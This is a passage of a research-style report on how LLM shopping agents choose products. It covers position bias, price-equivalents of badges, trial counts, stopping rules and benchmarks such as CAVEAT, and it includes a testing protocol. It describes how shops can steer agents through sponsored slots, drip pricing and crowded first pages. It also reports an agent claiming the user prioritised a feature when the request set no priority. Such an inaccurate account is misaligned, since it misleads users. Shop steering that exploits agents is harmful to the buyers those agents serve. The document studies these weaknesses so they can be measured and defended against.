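A 50% choice rate can come from an agent that picks at random or from one that follows only position. Suppose an experimenter adds a badge to one of two equal products and puts the badged product first in half of the trials. An agent that always picks the first product will pick the badged one in exactly 50% of trials, and an agent that picks at random will pick it in about 50%. Splitting the results by position distinguishes the two, because the agent that follows position picks the badged product in every trial where it comes first and in none of the others.

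In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested pairs of tools for placing orders. When the tools differed only in their names, all five models picked the first-listed tool in 92% to 100% of trials, and the rate for each name stayed near 50%. If position settles every trial, the experiment can't measure the effect of a name, and a coefficient near zero would be misleading. But when a request to send an email included a CC recipient and only one tool had a field for it, all five models picked that tool, even when it was listed second.

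Position can also hide part of a preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed experiments in which models chose between human-written and model-written texts. In the median run, order decided the outcome for 40% of the items. If an agent chooses one kind of text for 70% of the remaining items, its overall rate is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 62%. Counterbalancing removes the bias toward either text, but the average still understates the preference.

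Rates near 100% are also a problem because they have almost no room to rise. In a logit model with two options, a product wins 99.75% of the time if a cue gives it an advantage of 6, and 99.9994% of the time if a cue gives it an advantage of 12. In 100 trials, the product would probably win every time with either cue, although the second is twice as strong.

Buecheler and colleagues get around the ceiling by charging for the cue. They show a model two products that match in price, rating and specifications, add a sentence to one of them, and then raise that product's price in steps until the model picks it only half the time. The price premium at that point is the cue's price-equivalent. Let S(g) be the share of trials in which the model picks the product with the cue when it costs a fraction g more than the other. Then

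price-equivalent = inf { g : S(g) ≤ ½ },

which is the smallest premium at which the share falls to one half. S(g) is an average over four equally common arrangements, with the cue on either product and that product in either position.

For example, suppose a model picks $100 headphones with a badge in 62% of trials at an 8% premium and in 38% at a 12% premium. A straight line between those points crosses 50% at a 10% premium, so the badge is worth $10. In the study, six added sentences that each won at least 95% of trials at equal prices had price-equivalents from 1.6% to 21.4%. The study tested premiums only up to 26%, so it could give only a lower limit for a cue that still won at that premium.

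A cue's price-equivalent depends on how sensitive the model is to price as well as on the cue itself. If a cue adds δ to a product's log-odds and each percentage point of price subtracts λ, the price-equivalent is δ/λ. With δ = 2, the price-equivalent is 10% for a model with λ = 0.2 but 40% for a model with λ = 0.05. Comparing models therefore requires a control that measures λ, in which two products differ only in price.

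A conditional logit can also estimate a tag's price-equivalent, without repeated price rises. A seller whose product gains a tag can multiply the price by exp(−β_t / β_price) and keep the same sales. With a tag coefficient of 1 and a price coefficient of −2, the multiplier is exp(0.5), which is a 65% higher price. This assumes that the tag doesn't change the response to price. But Buecheler and colleagues found that GPT-4o's log-odds fell by about 1.1 per percentage point of price with no cue and by only about 0.3 with a strong bestseller claim. It is therefore safer to measure the price-equivalent by raising the price directly.

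### How many trials a test needs

Small tests miss small leanings. Suppose an agent picks one of two options 55% of the time, and an experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting this with the usual two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of independent trials needed is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780.

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and multiplies the standard deviation of a single choice by an agent with no leaning. The 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detection and multiplies the same quantity for an agent that leans 55 to 45. The 0.05 is the size of that leaning. With 100 trials, the same test would detect the leaning only about one time in six.

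Trials that reuse the same few products aren't independent, because the strength of the agent's leaning may differ between products. If the leaning varies between product pairs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the correlation between trials on the same pair is ρ = 0.05² / 0.25 = 0.01. N trials with m on each pair are then equivalent to N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent trials. For 780 trials on six pairs, that is about 340.

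More repeats can't fix this, because six pairs can never provide the equivalent of more than 6/ρ, or 600, independent trials. With 60 pairs, about 890 trials are enough. Buecheler and colleagues used six pairs in each of two categories and warn that their margins of error may be too narrow as a result. For one cue, estimates from single pairs ranged from 10% to more than 26%.

### From mock shops to live ones

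*ShopGym* (2026) provides the best evidence on whether mock shops resemble live ones. Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues built replicas of three real online shops. GPT-5 completed 72.7% of tasks on the real shops and 72.4% on the replicas, and its success rates on the two versions correlated at 0.954 across seven types of task. However, in 26.8% of matched runs, the agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other. Some of that disagreement is random, since unrelated runs with these success rates would disagree about 40% of the time. The replicas were tidier than the originals, which probably explains why the agent found the returns policy in 66.7% of runs on the replicas and 44.4% on the real shops.

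These results show whether an agent can complete a task, not whether it favours the top row equally on both versions. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) spread the right answers evenly over lists of different lengths and found that models' choices shifted toward the start as the lists grew, so a page of eight watches may understate the effect of position in a large catalogue. Mock shops may also overstate the effect, because they often combine a vague request with very similar products, and position matters most when there is little else to distinguish the products.

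*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that agents complete far fewer tasks on live sites than earlier results suggested, and that failures there can reflect either the agent's limits or the site's restrictions, which are hard to separate. Mock shops are therefore most useful for comparing one badge with another, or this month's model with last month's. They are a poor guide to how often an agent will buy the wrong thing in a real shop.

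### A protocol for testing an agent

Someone who runs an agent can check it with a few thousand short trials.

1. Collect about 60 pairs of comparable products or tools of the kind the agent handles, and write requests the way its users do. Fix the model version, instructions and settings.
2. Show the agent two copies of the same listing under neutral labels, swap the labels in half of the trials, and record how often it picks the first.
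3. Make one copy 5% cheaper and put it first half the time. Count how often the agent misses it in each position.
4. Match the price and rating within each pair, then add a badge to one product. Use all four arrangements of badge and position equally often. Four runs of each arrangement for 60 pairs make 960 trials. Report the results separately for each position.
5. If the agent picks the badged product more than 95% of the time, raise that product's price in steps until the rate falls to half. Repeat the steps without the badge to measure how much the agent cares about price.
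6. Write some requests with one checkable best answer and lists as long as the agent normally sees. Run them on a plain page, then with randomly chosen worse options at the top carrying badges, and compare how often the agent finds the best one.
7. Save everything and repeat the tests after each model update.

Model updates can greatly change the results. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that a slight preference for the bottom row had become a preference for the top row. One Fitbit watch's share of purchases fell by about 25 percentage points, although the products on sale were the same. The released model's preference for the top row grew between early August and late September 2025, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant change.

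Comparing two versions takes more trials than testing one, because both rates are uncertain. Detecting a change from 50% to 55% requires about 1,560 independent trials on each version, while detecting a change to 60% requires about 385.

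## Search and stopping, or which options the agent looks at

An agent writes a query, receives a ranked list of results, opens some of them, and then stops looking and chooses. The best option can drop out at any of these steps. For example, a search for "running watch" may miss a watch that its seller calls a "GPS tracker", or the agent may see the watch in the list but never open its page.

An agent can also read the results of one query and write a better one. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) covers 14.44 million requests that agents sent to a search service for research, in 3.97 million sessions, or about 3.6 per session. Logs like these contain no clicks, so they don't show which results an agent found useful. Mock shops are better for studying this, because the experimenter can record every page the agent opens.

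An example from *MemoryArena* (2026) shows why the decision to stop matters. GPT-5-mini searched for a gel moisturizer, opened the first result and bought it for $19.99. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash opened the same product, went back to look at others, and bought the fifth result for $13.45.

### When stopping early makes sense

Stopping early isn't always a mistake, because looking takes time and computing. The economist Martin Weitzman published a rule for when to stop in 1979, which *BEACON* (2025) restates. A buyer inspects offers one at a time, pays a cost c for each inspection, and can take the best offer so far at any point. If that offer is worth z, the expected improvement from one more inspection is

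H(z) = ∫ (y − z) dF(y), taken over all y above z,

where F is the distribution of values among the offers. The buyer should continue while H(z) is greater than c and stop once the best offer reaches r, the value at which H(r) = c.

Suppose watches are worth anything from 0 to 100 points to a user, with every value equally likely. Then H(z) = (100 − z)²/200. If each inspection takes away 2 points, r is 80. On average, the buyer inspects five watches and ends up with one worth 90. If each inspection takes away half a point, r rises to 90, and the buyer inspects ten watches on average.

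The rule assumes that the buyer knows F and that each offer is an independent draw from it. A shop that controls the order of offers can break the second assumption. If it earns most on a watch worth 81, it can show that watch first, and a buyer with a threshold of 80 will accept it and end up 9 points below the average result of an unbiased search. This wouldn't work on a buyer with a threshold of 90. An agent that reads pages quickly and with little effort should have a high threshold, so it should be harder to exploit than a person.

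Real buyers rarely know the distribution F. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (Ma, 2026) works out the best policy for a user who must judge the quality of a results page while reading it. The user stops when the best result so far is good enough compared with what the rest of the page seems likely to offer. That is sensible on a page nobody has manipulated, but a shop could exploit it by surrounding a mediocre product with worse ones, so that the product stands out and further searching looks pointless.

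Agents don't seem to follow either rule closely. *DoGBench* (2026) cites two studies of this. In SeekBench, search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. In CaRT, models relied on superficial signals such as the number of turns. Agents can also search for too long. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) examined agents that kept querying a search tool after judging its results useless. A small Qwen model stopped earlier when told that it could answer without evidence, but it did so regardless of what it had found. Telling agents that their steps were limited mostly made them stop at the deadline.

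### Nine shops with something to promote

Li and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, tested whether shops can exploit the way agents search. Their CAVEAT benchmark has nine mock marketplaces, which sell general goods, groceries, restaurant meals, short-term lodging, freelance services, sneakers, sports gear, handmade goods and second-hand items. Each has product pages, a cart, a checkout and a working search with filters and sorting.

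Every request combines requirements, such as a price under $1,000, with preferences, such as the lightest laptop. Among the products that meet all the requirements, exactly one is best on every preference, so the agent never has to weigh one preference against another. Other products beat it on one preference but fail a requirement, so sorting by a single feature and taking the top result doesn't work. The main set has 52 tasks with about 70 products each.

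Each shop can switch on eight steering mechanisms, or ways of drawing buyers toward the products it promotes. None of them involves a false statement. For instance, a low-stock notice matches the actual stock, and the agent can find every price before it pays.

Five models did each task three times with the steering mechanisms off and three times with them on. They bought the best product in 78.6% of runs with the mechanisms off and 17.3% with them on. Even the most robust model, GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI, July 2026) at a low reasoning setting, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%.

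Most of the lost purchases went to promoted products. Each task had six of these, and agents bought one in 1.3% of runs without steering and 62.8% with it. For Grok 4.3, the rate with steering was 91.7%. The wrong purchases made with steering were also poor substitutes on average, scoring about 0.11 on Li and colleagues' scale. The scale runs from 0, for a product that fails a requirement or barely meets them all, to 1, for the best product.

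These results describe shops whose interests always conflict with the user's, because the promoted products never include the best one. The results therefore don't show how often real shops mislead agents. A real shop may promote the product that is best for the user, and then the same mechanisms would help the user.

### Which mechanisms do the damage

Li and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6-Sol at low reasoning effort in the general store, switching on one mechanism at a time. The table shows the share of 60 runs in which the model bought the best product.

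| Mechanism | What changes in the shop | Best product bought |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 100.0% |
| Sponsored placement | Promoted products take labelled slots near the top of the results | 63.3% |
| Preferential ranking | The default order and the recommendations put promoted products first | 75.0% |
| Drip pricing | Results show the basic version's price, and only the product page shows the price of the version the user needs | 83.3% |
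| Defaults and bundling | Add-ons or upgrades are preselected or favoured | 90.0% |
| Promotional framing | Promoted products carry discount badges and reference prices | 93.3% |
| Friction | Reaching other products or undoing a default takes extra steps | 95.0% |
| Trust signals | Promoted products get badges and display their ratings more prominently | 96.7% |
| Scarcity and social proof | Promoted products carry low-stock or popularity notices | 98.3% |
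| All eight | | 51.7% |

The two most damaging mechanisms both determine what the agent sees first. Li and colleagues conclude that every mechanism reduces good purchases on its own, but the evidence for the weakest ones is thin. The scarcity result rests on one failed run out of 60, and the results for trust signals, friction and promotional framing rest on two to four failures each, which could be due to chance.

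The drops from each of the eight mechanisms alone add up to 105 percentage points, but all eight together produce a drop of 48. The mechanisms therefore seem to exploit largely the same weaknesses, and a shop that used only sponsored placement would get most of the effect.

### One product moved to a sponsored slot

The finding about sponsored products could mean only that agents open whatever is near the top. To check this, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product per task from its normal place to a sponsored slot near the top of the search results, keeping the request, the products and their features the same.

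Agents opened the product in 45 of 60 runs when it was in its normal place, and never bought it. When it was in the sponsored slot, they opened it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. The 15 extra visits can explain at most 15 of those purchases, so at least 33 came from something else. Prominence therefore changed how agents judged the product as well as whether they opened it.

This could happen in two ways. The agent might treat a slot near the top as a sign of quality and rate the product more highly. Or it might rate the product the same as before but see it earlier, find that it meets the requirements and buy it without opening the better ones. Li and colleagues favour an explanation of the second kind, which they call premature search closure. Counting the runs, out of 48, in which the agent also opened the best product would help distinguish between the two explanations. The "Sponsored"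 label is an unlikely cause, since on its own it tends to deter agents.

### Page 1 of 88

The problem is worse in a large catalogue. A harder version of the benchmark has five tasks, each with 2,112 products over 88 pages of results. The best product is never on the first page in the default order, but an agent can reach it by turning pages, filtering or sorting.

GPT-5.6-Sol at high reasoning effort found and bought the best product in 90% of runs without steering. With steering, promoted products filled the first page, and in all 50 runs the agent stopped there and bought a product that met the requirements but wasn't the best.

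The agent was allowed 250 steps, and no run in the study used them all, so it had time to keep searching. It could also find the product, as the runs without steering show, and giving it a fixed record of the request and a tool for checking its search before buying raised its success rate with steering from 0% to 80%. It behaved as if it could stop searching once a product met the user's requirements. That standard is far too low when the user has asked for the lightest or cheapest product, and the shop can easily find something that meets it.

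Early stopping also weakens competition between sellers. *Limits of Disclosure in Search Markets* (2025) models competition as depending on how many firms a buyer considers, rather than how many are in the market. If agents never look past the first page of 24 products, the other 2,088 sellers put no pressure on those 24 to offer a better price.

### Mistakes in comparing what was found

Stopping early also creates unnecessary trade-offs between the user's preferences. In another test on the large catalogue, Li and colleagues changed only the order of two preferences in the request. For example, one version asked for a laptop that was light and had a long battery life, and the other put battery life first. The agent always stopped within the first three pages and never reached the product that was best on both preferences.

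The agent therefore had to choose between a lighter laptop and one that lasted longer, and it usually favored whichever feature came first in the request. Among the products it had inspected, it bought the one that was best on the first-stated preference in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. In its explanations, the agent said that the user wanted to prioritize that feature, although the request gave no priority.

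A human assistant might make the same guess, since people often mention what matters most to them first. The guess would have done no harm if the agent had searched far enough to find the laptop that was best on both criteria. The agent could also have told the user about the trade-off.

Some agents find the best product and then reject it by mistake. Li and colleagues identified 23 runs in which the agent misread, forgot or misjudged a decisive fact, most often by confusing the list price with the price the user would pay. A shop can encourage such errors by revealing prices late. With only drip pricing switched on, the smaller GPT-5.6-Terra bought the drip-priced product in 35 of 60 runs.

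### Newer models and more reasoning

In the general store with about 70 products per task, newer models were harder to steer. At low reasoning effort, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 almost never bought the best product when all eight mechanisms were on. GPT-5.5 bought it in 11.7% of runs and GPT-5.6-Sol in 51.7%. Within the GPT-5.6 family, larger models did better. The smallest, Luna, bought the best product in 0% of runs, and the middle one, Terra, in 11.7%.

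Luna's failure had little to do with the shop's steering. It bought promoted products in only 13.3% of runs, but its other purchases were also poor. GPT-5 bought promoted products in 91.7% of runs, so it was following the shop's promotions.

Increasing reasoning effort helped most. Moving GPT-5.6-Sol from low to high effort raised its rate from 51.7% to 90.0%. GPT-5.5 improved from 11.7% to 50.0% with medium effort but gained nothing more at high effort. By contrast, Sun and colleagues found that reasoning did not make Qwen models less sensitive to cues in shopping questions. In those questions the model already had both products and all the facts, whereas in a shop an agent that reasons more may also open more pages and check more prices.

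High-effort GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded in 90% of steered runs with 70 products but in none with 2,112. A good score in a small mock shop is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will search a large one.

### Taking the first offer

In some markets the options arrive as messages, so the agent has to decide whether to wait for another one. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which agents for customers deal with agents for restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks about prices and amenities, receives proposals and pays for one. The table shows which proposal the agents accepted, in percent, according to Microsoft's blog post on the paper. It omits Qwen3-14B, which rarely completed a payment.

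| Model | First proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80 | 13.3 | 6.7 |

GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate in the paper when hiring contractors, choosing the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. All these figures are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on only about 15 purchases. Even so, 14 out of 15 is far more than the five expected by chance.

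The agents preferred the first offer they received, but they did not favor the business listed first in the search results. When the search returned three identical businesses, the leading models chose each about equally often, regardless of its position in the list.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that responding quickly gives a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over offering better quality. This overstates the result, because they don't say that the competing proposals differed in quality. If the proposals were equally good, the customer lost nothing by taking the first one and saved time. The test shows that agents don't wait, but it doesn't measure how much better a later offer would have to be for agents to choose it.

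Another experiment in the paper gives better evidence of harm. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit (the value of what they got minus what they paid) fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. An agent could have ignored the extra results, so a longer list shouldn't have made it do worse.

Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash messaged over a hundred, but its customers still did worse with the longer list. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a wider search brings in more unsuitable businesses, so an early proposal is more likely to be poor, and the agents then accept it. When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

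Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a 2026 follow-up, tests how newer models handle a first offer they should refuse. A buying agent negotiates with one seller for up to ten rounds, and the seller always opens above the most the user would pay. The benchmark scores the final price and how closely the agent behaved like a competent negotiator. GPT-4.1 did badly on both in 95% of tasks. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash negotiated diligently but still got a poor price in roughly 90% of tasks.

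The newer models no longer accept the first offer automatically, but their persistence gains the user very little. The benchmark has only one seller, so it can't show whether the models would wait for another seller's offer.

Training can teach an agent to explore before it commits. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) gives an example in which the agent is the seller and three buyers open with nearly equal bids of $9.00 to $10.50. The untrained agent dealt only with the buyer who bid $10.50, whose budget was $25.40, and never discovered that another buyer could pay $40.11. After reinforcement learning, the agent quoted its list price of $34.99 to all three buyers before it settled on one.

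## Position in the list

An agent can examine every option and still favour one because of where it appears. Allouah and colleagues measured this effect in a mock shop, where a single screenshot shows the model all eight products. The agent doesn't need to scroll or open pages to see them, so any advantage of the top row must come from how it chooses among them.

The position coefficients come from the randomized pages and conditional logit described earlier. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made 3,756 to 3,953 choices from the grid of two rows and four columns.

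### Rows and columns

In August 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 had a coefficient of 1.224 for the top row and coefficients of −0.297, 0.557 and 0.416 for the first three columns. The bottom row and the fourth column are the baseline, so their coefficients are 0. If all eight products are identical, everything in the formula except position cancels out, and each position's share of the choices is

share = exp(row + column) / Σ exp(row + column),

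where the sum runs over the eight positions. The numerator is exp(0) = 1 for the bottom right corner, exp(1.224 + 0.557) = 5.94 for the second column of the top row, and exp(1.224 − 0.297) = 2.53 for the top left corner. The eight values add up to 22.02. The bottom right corner therefore gets 4.5% of the choices, the second column of the top row gets 27.0%, and the top left corner gets 11.5%. An agent that ignored position would choose each one 12.5% of the time.

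The table gives the results of the same calculation for all three models, in percent, with columns numbered from the left.

| Model | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 4 | Bottom 1 | Bottom 2 | Bottom 3 | Bottom 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5 | 27.0 | 23.4 | 15.4 | 3.4 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.4 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 12.2 | 13.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.1 | 8.1 | 20.1 | 17.1 | 9.3 | 5.8 | 14.3 | 12.1 |

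All three models favoured the top row, which received 77% of Claude's choices, 74% of GPT-4.1's and 59% of Gemini's. Their column preferences differed, with Claude favouring the middle, GPT-4.1 the far left and Gemini the right half. GPT-4.1 would choose a product in the top left corner three times as often as average, while Claude would choose it slightly less often than average, so no single position is best for all three models.

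Some of the cell values may be wrong, because the formula adds a row effect to a column effect and can't represent an effect specific to one corner. If the only effect is that GPT-4.1 picks the top left corner more often, the formula will spread part of it over the whole left column, and the 13.1% for the bottom left corner will be too high.

The row and price coefficients together show how much more a seller could charge for a product in a higher row without losing sales. For Claude, the coefficients are 1.224 and −1.623, so a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top row could charge exp(1.224 / 1.623) = 2.13 times as much, a premium of 113%. The premium is 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini.

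These premiums are uncertain because only about 1% of the listings had their price doubled or more. Ratings give a more reliable comparison: moving up a row had about the same effect as an extra 0.25 stars for Claude, 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and 0.06 for Gemini. The effect for Claude is still large, because the good products in a typical shop may differ by only a few tenths of a star.

### The same products as plain text

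Allouah and colleagues tested whether the top row's advantage comes only from how the models process pictures. They gave the models the same kind of randomized product data as a ranked list in JSON, a text format for structured data, with no images or page layout. The percentage shares for eight identical products, again calculated from the published coefficients, are below.

| Model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
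|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2 | 15.9 | 15.7 | 11.3 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.4 | 10.5 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 12.8 | 11.2 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.5 | 14.3 | 21.9 | 7.6 | 9.5 | 8.9 | 10.2 | 11.1 |

Position clearly matters without pictures too. Claude's preference falls steadily down the list, while GPT-4.1 mainly favours the first product and treats the rest more evenly. For Gemini, only the third position has a statistically clear advantage over the last, but its results are less certain because the study used only 100 pages per category for it.

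Claude's results also show that it doesn't simply choose the first product. It chose the first product in the text list 30% of the time, but the top left product in the grid, which also comes first in reading order, only 11.5% of the time. The layout affects which position benefits, so a result from a shop's website may not hold for its data feed.

### What instructions change

Allouah and colleagues then added an instruction not to be influenced by a product's position, and in another version they also added the sentence "The user is price sensitive." The table gives the price-equivalent of moving from the bottom row to the top row of the grid, calculated from the September 2025 coefficients.

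| Model | Original instructions | Ignore position | Ignore position, and the user is price sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +105% | +80% | +11% |
| GPT-4.1 | +97% | +75% | +7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +40% | +23% | −3% |

Telling the models to ignore position left most of the effect in place. Allouah and colleagues report no statistically significant change in the position coefficients of Claude and GPT-4.1, which seems too pessimistic for Claude. Its row coefficient fell from 1.250 to 1.039, with standard errors of about 0.045 each, so the drop was more than three times the standard error of the difference. The instruction probably helped somewhat, but far too little to rely on.

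The sentence about price worked much better, mostly by increasing the weight the models gave to price. Claude's price coefficient went from −1.762 to −5.644 and GPT-4.1's from −1.750 to −9.243. The row coefficients changed less, falling to about 0.6 for both models. In the text list, the same sentence left GPT-4.1 with no clear preference for the first product, while Claude still had one.

Position has the most influence when the goal is vague, as in the original request, which doesn't say whether the user wants the cheapest watch, the best-rated one or something in between. A more specific request helps only if it states the user's actual goal, since a user who cares about battery life gains nothing from an agent that shops mainly on price.

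### When merit outweighs position

Small differences in merit can outweigh a better position, even though a premium of 113% suggests otherwise. In the dominance tests described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 almost always chose the listing that was 1% cheaper. The published coefficients predict that it would buy that listing only about 13% of the time, because a 1% discount barely changes the odds.

The prediction fails because the coefficients come from pages where products differed in brand, description, price, rating and reviews all at once. A slightly lower price matters little on such a page, but it determines the choice when it is the only difference. The effect of position therefore varies with how hard the options are to compare, and one clear difference can cancel it.

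Even a clear difference between listings doesn't always decide the choice, since Claude sometimes failed to buy the one with the slightly higher rating. It still bought that listing much more often than the coefficients predict, which is only about 18% of the time.

Research on models that grade text supports the same idea. *Judging the Judges* covers more than 150,000 evaluations in which 15 models compared answers written by other models. Position bias depended strongly on the quality gap between the answers and only weakly on the length of the text.

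Easy questions can also conceal a position effect that would appear on harder ones. *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) tested four models on exam questions with the answers in every possible order, or 24 orders for a question with four answers. If a question is easy for a model, the model will pick the correct answer in all 24 orders, so its score shows no effect of order, but it may still favor the first answer on harder questions. A test of a shopping agent that includes only obvious bargains would miss a position effect for the same reason.

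The quality of the options also affects which position models favour. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) tested models on pairs of résumés and pairs of colours at four levels of quality. The models tended to choose the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. Llama 3 8B, for example, favoured the first résumé in the top two quality levels and the second in the bottom two. The pattern was similar across models, but the quality level at which the preference switched varied.

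This could happen if a good first option seems acceptable and a poor one makes the alternative look more attractive, but the choices alone don't show that this is the cause. If the result carries over to shopping, a position effect measured among well-reviewed watches may reverse in a category where everything is mediocre. Averaging the results from the two categories could then make a strongly biased agent look neutral.

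### Why transformers have position effects

Researchers noticed effects of this kind well before AI agents began choosing products. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave language models a set of documents and a question that one of the documents answered. The models did best when that document was near the start or end of the set, and the paper's title became the name for this pattern.

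Part of the explanation lies in the transformer, the type of neural network behind these models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, every token's internal representation takes in information from other tokens. The share that token i takes from token j is called an attention weight:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik).

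Here s_ij is a score, computed from tokens i and j, for how relevant j is to i. Models that write text also have a causal mask, which restricts the sum to token i and the tokens before it. The mask is needed because these models are trained to predict each token from only the tokens before it.

The causal mask gives early tokens an advantage, because every later token can use information from them while they can use information from few others. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows how this advantage builds up over layers. Suppose there are eight tokens, and each gives equal weight to itself and every token before it. After one layer, the last token gets one eighth of its information from each token.

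In the second layer, the last token again draws equally on all eight, but these now contain information from the tokens before them. The first token is part of every one of them, while the last token is part of only itself. Token j's total share is

(1/8) × (1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/8),

which is 34% for the first token and 1.6% for the last. With more and more layers, the first token's share would approach 100%. Earlier theory predicted this kind of collapse for networks made only of attention, but real models don't behave that way.

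*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference by including residual connections, through which each layer adds to a token's existing representation instead of replacing it. If each layer in the toy example keeps half of the old representation and mixes in half from attention, the eight shares after two layers are 14.7%, 11.6%, 10.1%, 9.0%, 8.2%, 7.6%, 7.1% and 31.6%. The last token keeps much of its own information, the first still benefits from the mask, and the tokens between them get smaller shares. The shares form a lopsided version of the U shape in *Lost in the Middle*.

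Position encoding, the part of the network that represents where each token is, also affects the shape. Common forms of it reduce the attention weight between tokens that are far apart, which favours recent text. The mask has the opposite effect, favouring early text, and which effect is stronger depends on the network. Herasimchyk and colleagues find that the mask, the residual connections and the position encoding together often produce a broad U shape. They also show that in a network with infinitely many layers, whether influence collapses onto the start of the text depends on the total amount of mixing that attention does across the layers.

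The theory explains why a transformer might have a position effect, but it can't predict which watch an agent will buy. Each product listing spans many tokens, and the first product isn't at the start of the context because the experiments put instructions before it. Claude's preference for the middle columns is also hard to derive from a U shape. The theory describes a tendency of the architecture that training can strengthen or weaken.

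Training data probably adds its own bias towards the top of a list. Search results, bestseller lists and "top ten" articles usually put the best or most popular item first, so a model trained on millions of such pages could favour early positions even if its architecture treated all positions equally. The companies publish little about how they build and train their models, so nobody outside them can say how much each cause contributes to the effects in the mock shop.

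### Attention in a network and attention in economics

"Attention" has two easily confused meanings here. In Barber and Odean's work on investors, attention determines which stocks a person considers at all. In salience theory, it is how much a buyer cares about price compared with quality when choosing. Researchers test both ideas by observing choices.

The attention weights a_ij in a transformer are intermediate values that set the proportions in which it mixes information. A large model computes many separate sets of them, in parallel parts of each layer. Their formula looks like the conditional logit, but the logit gives the chance of choosing a product.

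A model can give an item a high attention weight without preferring it or even making much use of it. Attention sinks, which are often the very first tokens in the context, receive large weights from later tokens although they carry little useful information. A listing might also receive a high weight because it contains the fact that rules it out, such as the wrong size. The formula gives every unmasked token a weight above zero, so even a watch that has no effect on the decision gets some weight.

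If the agent never opens the page a product is on, the product has no tokens in the context and therefore no attention weights. Attention weights may help explain a position effect afterwards, but they can't replace an experiment that moves the product and counts the purchases.

### Position effects in newer models

The Gemini 2.5 Flash update raised the model's top-row coefficient from −0.071 to 0.586. For identical products, this increased the top row's share of choices from 48% to 64%. In the main experiment, the official release's share rose from 59% to 66% in under two months, although the model's name stayed the same.

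Allouah and colleagues later extended their tests to newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Position still mattered, and its effect still differed from model to model, so they reject the idea that one rank is best for every model. Preferences for particular products also changed. According to Agile Brand Guide's *Brand Visibility for Agentic Commerce (BVAC)*, a marketing guide that summarizes the study, one Fitbit watch's share of purchases rose from about 45% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 77% with Claude Opus 4.5, but fell from 25% with GPT-4.1 to 6% with GPT-5.1.

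Reasoning, which the original experiments left out, may cause a much larger change. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models at different levels of reasoning effort and compared them with data on human shoppers. The agents searched more extensively than people did. Like people, they were less likely to inspect lower-ranked listings, but rank affected them less than it affected people.

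Unlike the human shoppers, the agents inspected listings in the middle of the page least often. This resembles the U shape in *Lost in the Middle*, although that paper measured how well models use text already in their context, not which listings they open. Higher reasoning effort reduced the penalty for middle listings in every model that had it. Position affected the final choice mainly at lower reasoning effort.

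Wadi and Ma conclude that what a listing says may matter more to agents than its position in the list. That fits the results from CAVEAT's smaller shop, but not those from its 88-page catalogue, where the agent didn't go past a first page of promoted products even with high reasoning effort.

Strong position effects also persist in simpler tasks. In *Gemini picks whichever web page it reads first 92% of the time*, a test by the search marketing firm DEJAN, Gemini 3.6 Flash compared pairs of commercial web pages that it had written itself and chose the first page in 92.4% of its votes. When the task is only to find a single relevant fact in a long text, by contrast, modern models locate it almost perfectly among hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens, according to OpenTrain AI's summary of recent research.

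The same models can be surprisingly bad at identifying position. When asked for the second-to-last line of a two-line code snippet, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong line most of the time. If models often can't tell where an item is in a list, that might partly explain why instructions to disregard position work so poorly, though none of these studies tested the connection.

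## Ratings, badges and persuasive sentences

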